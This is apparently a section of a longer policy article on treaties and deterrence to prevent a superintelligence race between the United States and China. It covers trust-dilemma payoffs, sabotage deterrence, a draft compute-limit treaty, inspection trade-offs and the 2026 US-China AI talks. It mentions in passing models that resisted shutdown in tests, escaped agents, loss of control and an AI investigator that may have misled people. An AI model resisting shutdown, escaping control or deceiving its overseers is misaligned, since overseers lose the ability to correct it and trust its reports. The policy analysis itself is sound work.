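One argument for accepting a ban, despite the capabilities states would give up, starts from the beliefs of people who want to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. If both assumptions are true, they argue, a race defeats its own purpose.

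A government that expected the leader in an AI race to become able to disarm it would have a strong reason to act first, perhaps by attacking data centres or chip factories. If it could steal the model instead, the leader would have funded its rival's progress. Katzke and Futerman see little hope of avoiding these outcomes. They argue that a rival that did not understand the stakes would not be racing, that a project of that size would be very hard to hide, and that a rival that still expected to win would have to be so close behind that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

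An AI system strong enough to defeat every army would also be the worst one to lose control of. The leading state's AI would have to improve extremely fast to get so far ahead that nobody could catch up or intervene, which would leave little time to check each version. Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people who ran it might be able to overthrow their own government.

People who think a race is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but prefers to race if the other races. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's own table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, but the argument only works the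 other way round.)

Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*. Its expected payoff is 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, from racing, so it does better to hold back if *q* is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. With payoffs like these, inspections could be far from perfect and still give a state enough confidence in its rival to hold back.

But the result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If a lone racer got 9 instead of 2, a state would have to be at least 50 per cent confident that its rival would comply before complying itself. If a lone racer got more than 10, a state would race however much it trusted its rival. The argument should therefore persuade a government that expects the winner to suffer a war, an escape or a coup. A government that expects to win safely is more like the confident state in the earlier two-state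 example, which had no reason to sign.

Another example in the paper shows how even a frightened government might race. In it, the United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. If inspections cut the chance of China building one to 5 per cent, the United States would stop, by the same reasoning.

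Katzke and Futerman have a narrow ban in mind. They think arms control for AI in general would probably fail because military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart, but that superintelligence would be easier to control because it would need the very largest data centres and no economy depends on it yet. This reasoning applies less well to automated AI research, the most obvious route to superintelligence. Companies already automate AI research to develop ordinary products, often with the same chips. If a treaty banned only the final step, each state could legally come very close to superintelligence.

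### Threatening sabotage instead of signing a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree that one state's bid for superintelligence would threaten all the others, whether or not that state kept control of the system. But they do not expect a voluntary halt to prevent such a bid, because "militaries desire precisely these hazardous capabilities" and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

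"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that states will deter one another by threatening sabotage, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state would spy on its rival's project and could then secretly corrupt the training, attack the data centre's power or cooling, or, as a last resort, bomb it. Burying the data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

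A state would mainly give up fully automated AI research at full speed. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year, and they think loss of control would then be highly likely with today's safeguards. They want states to keep most other military uses of AI, and they urge governments to adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully integrate AI into command and control.

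In their proposal, they take seriously how much states want these capabilities, and fear that officials would accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A 10 per cent chance is more than 30,000 times as high.

States would find it hard to know when to strike. A laboratory automating its research may use much the same chips, engineers and models as one building better supply agents for an army. If automation increases gradually, there may be no obvious moment when a permitted project becomes a forbidden one. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that states need to tell the two kinds of project apart, and suggest that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to allow inspections. Deterrence would then depend on many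 of the same checks as a treaty.

Secret sabotage is also a poor warning. Training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, which helps a saboteur avoid detection, but a government that mistakes sabotage for a software fault will not learn that its rival wants it to stop. If a government wrongly blames its rival for an ordinary failure, it may retaliate for an attack that never happened.

The proposal leaves room for treaties. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences that both had wanted, so wanting a capability does not by itself rule out an agreement to limit it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could similarly promise not to fortify their data centres.

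### A treaty that would cost a great deal

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept much greater sacrifices. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and then bring in the rest of the world.

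The draft suggests banning any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The 100,000-chip run in the earlier calculation would use about 350 times the 10²⁴ limit.

States would also have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed and usage assumed earlier, they would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. A developer with a single hidden cluster of that size could break the monitoring rules quite quickly but would struggle to train a forbidden model.

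A limit on computing power would weaken as training methods improved, so the treaty would restrict research on those methods too. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

States could keep using today's models and develop narrow systems such as self-driving cars. On IFP's estimate, American models would stay about eight months ahead, because Chinese developers could not legally do the training and research needed to catch up. The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead, China would give up the chance to close it, and both would lose the military and economic benefits of later models.

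The treaty makes sense if the danger is as large as its drafters believe. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable and think nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe.

The agreement would also have to be worldwide. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China also paused but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, developers in another country might catch up in a couple of years. The draft therefore provides for sanctions and, if those fail, action to disrupt forbidden projects, which could bring back the dangers of sabotage.

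The drafters concede that the political will for a ban does not yet exist, though a few politicians support one. In November 2026, according to VOA, the American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. But Trump said that month that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States should refuse all such treaties. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they argue that American courts would enforce a treaty at home while China's Communist Party ignored it. Because China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, they think it would gain from a treaty that slowed its rivals while it carried on.

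The possibility that China would cheat is a serious objection to a treaty without inspections, but the evidence for it is fairly thin and comes mainly from China's conduct under trade agreements. The examples of broken arms treaties involve Germany after the First World War and the Soviet Union. They show that some governments cheat and that others may fail to respond, but not how often China would get away with cheating.

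Dodge and Hochberg also think that inspections of AI are nearly impossible, because the same model can write a legal document or a fraudulent email, and an inspector who counts equipment will see no difference. (Claude largely wrote this part of the article, according to the article's footnote.) The argument is persuasive when applied to a ban on particular uses, but weaker when applied to a limit on large training runs, because these need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity.

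Some opponents of a ban would rather deny China chips, software and talent, and have the United States advance as quickly as possible. But their own examples show that these restrictions are hard to enforce too. A Reuters review of more than 50 public tender documents found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. If China can hide computing power from treaty inspectors, it can probably hide some of it from American export officials as well.

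Their strategy would also do little about loss of control. They accept that some models have resisted shutdown in tests, and they worry about such models spreading. Yet keeping Chinese systems weak would not make American systems obey, and a faster American programme would be harder to oversee.

Supporters of AI safety also have doubts about rival governments. In January 2026, Dario Amodei doubted that anyone could persuade authoritarian states to stop developing powerful AI. By September he was more willing to seek restraint, and in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* he called for placing outside evaluators in laboratories, coordination among companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation.

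Amodei may still hold his earlier doubt, because a slowdown would require a rival to give up less than a halt would. The only step Anthropic committed to without waiting for others was accepting outside evaluators, which makes the company less secretive but lets it keep all its models. Slowing down would also reduce its lead, and he wanted competitors and other countries to take part in that.

### What inspectors might learn

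Inspection adds a second drawback to a treaty, because inspectors who see enough to be sure that a state is complying may also learn secrets that could help its enemy in a war. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman summarise, think this is the main reason arms control is so rare.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why the problem is worse for some technologies. Its severity depends on whether inspectors can distinguish military uses from civilian ones, and on how widely the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, which reveals more that has nothing to do with the treaty when the technology is widely used.

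Missiles in silos are fairly easy to monitor because they are large, stay in one place and look unlike anything civilian. Biological weapons are much harder to monitor. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the same fermenter could make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, in a factory full of unrelated commercial secrets.

Large computing clusters lie in between. They are easy to find because they need a lot of power, cooling and specialised chips. But one cluster may train a commercial model, analyse intelligence and run military software. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might need to know how many chips the cluster has, how they are connected and what they are running. From this they could work out how quickly the state could mobilise its computing power in a crisis and which buildings are used for secret work.

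This can prevent an agreement that both sides want. Suppose, for example, that a ban is worth 8 to each state before inspection. A state that cheats gains 6 if undetected and loses 6 if caught, so inspectors must catch more than half of all cheating to deter it.

| Type of inspection | Chance of catching a cheat | Value of the secrets revealed | What the ban is worth to a state that complies |
|---|---|---|---|
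| Satellite images and power use | 30% | 1 | 7, but cheating pays |
| Records from the chips | 60% | 5 | 3 |
| Full access to the site | 95% | 12 | −4 |

Only the chip records would make the treaty work. If they revealed secrets worth 9 instead of 5, each state would have to choose between a treaty it could not trust and one that left it worse off.

Better technology will not necessarily solve this. AI could help inspectors spot a forbidden run in a mass of records, but also work out a laboratory's plans from records that look harmless. Daley adds that a rival could store the data and analyse it years later with stronger AI. A government that fears this will release less data. Its rival will be less certain that the government is complying, and will demand more access.

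States also make a political decision about how certain they need to be that others are complying. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which would have needed the most intrusive inspections.

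Daley proposes inspections designed to reveal whether a state is complying and as little else as possible. The inspected state could check what the inspectors had collected and kept. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but not against a government's intelligence service.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect a site and report only its verdict. Both governments would have to trust that system, which could be difficult. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the evidence and could not rule out that it had misled them.

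### Why a leader may refuse

A treaty can disadvantage the leading country even if it bans nothing. The agreement Daley examines would require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them, but each could still train any model it liked. Liu Chong's graded scheme also begins with notification, well before any pause.

A state that expected its lead to be temporary might accept this, since it would get warning of its rival's progress in return. But a state that expected a large lead to become permanent would not want to reveal its own progress, because its rival would welcome the warning and could use it to respond in time.

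Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive prize should make both states cautious, but Daley shows that it could make the leading state secretive, which complicates the case for a trust dilemma. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the leading state thinks it could survive winning.

*Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI, short for super intelligence, is his administration's name for AI. Trump also said he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it destroyed trillions of dollars of value. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called American laboratories' lead the country's best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On that view, a treaty that reduced the lead would make the United States less safe.

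China may see less to gain from superintelligence. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that China sees several races and concentrates on using AI throughout its economy. If so, a ban on superintelligence would block little that China was planning to build. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Joe Biden, doubts that China is behind by choice. He points out that the heads of its leading laboratories complain about a shortage of computing power.

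China could lose more from a ban if Remler is right, but it would have a reason to sign either way. A country that does not want superintelligence, or does not expect to build it first, benefits from stopping a rival that might build it first. For the same reason, the United States may ask why it should stop when it is ahead.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Neither side gave anything up. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

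His remark is hard to reconcile with Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China strongly prefers arms control for AI. China has called for international rules, but it may much prefer rules it helps write to American limits on what it can build. Sceptics in each country suspect that the other wants a treaty to hold their own country back.

The promise on nuclear launch followed in November 2024. The Trump administration then showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic's Mythos Preview alarmed both governments in spring 2026. In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent said one aim was to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors.

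That aim restricts terrorists and criminals rather than governments, but it could still require governments to give up something valuable. If the two countries stopped companies from publishing the weights of powerful models, China would lose a way to spread its technology abroad, since its companies have relied heavily on open models.

In September the two leaders agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and on further talks, with the next round due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Bessent thought future talks might cover uncontrollable agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. War on the Rocks points out that neither the dialogue nor the channel includes verification, enforcement, or limits on what either country may develop.

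A state could give away secrets by using the channel. If Washington told Beijing that an American agent had broken into a power company, it might also reveal what its best models could do. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

A communication channel can be useful even if it restrains nobody. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. An AI hotline could stop a government from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack, but it would not make the agent less likely to escape. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that current relations allow.

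Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). It is unclear whether the planned November round took place, because reports from the Shenzhen summit describe what Trump and Xi said to each other about AI but not a separate meeting of their negotiators.

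### An agreement that leaves competition alone

The understanding that Bessent reported after Shenzhen, that people should be involved in every military decision made with AI, sounds more demanding but can be read narrowly. A commander who orders a thousand drones to attack a port has been involved, even if the drones then choose their own targets. On the narrowest reading, a state would give up only AI that starts a major operation by itself. There is little evidence that commanders in either country want to hand over that decision.

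Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That may explain why the leaders could agree on it. In the same week, Washington tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports. Two months earlier, Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd.

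The two governments may understand the promise differently. Rediff quotes an account by China's state news agency in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Because there is no written text, either government could deny breaking the agreement without hiding what it had done.

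### The deadline at the end of 2026

Governments are almost certain to miss the Global Call's deadline. The framework António Guterres wants may not arrive until late 2027, and he did not ask for prohibitions. The understandings between Washington and Beijing are much narrower than the campaign demanded.

A missed deadline is only weak evidence that governments refused to give up AI capabilities. The campaign never specified its red lines, so governments did not have to say which capabilities they would forgo. It also gave them little more than 15 months. Experts spent two decades developing the monitoring methods for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, according to Daley, and they could build on existing arms control institutions.
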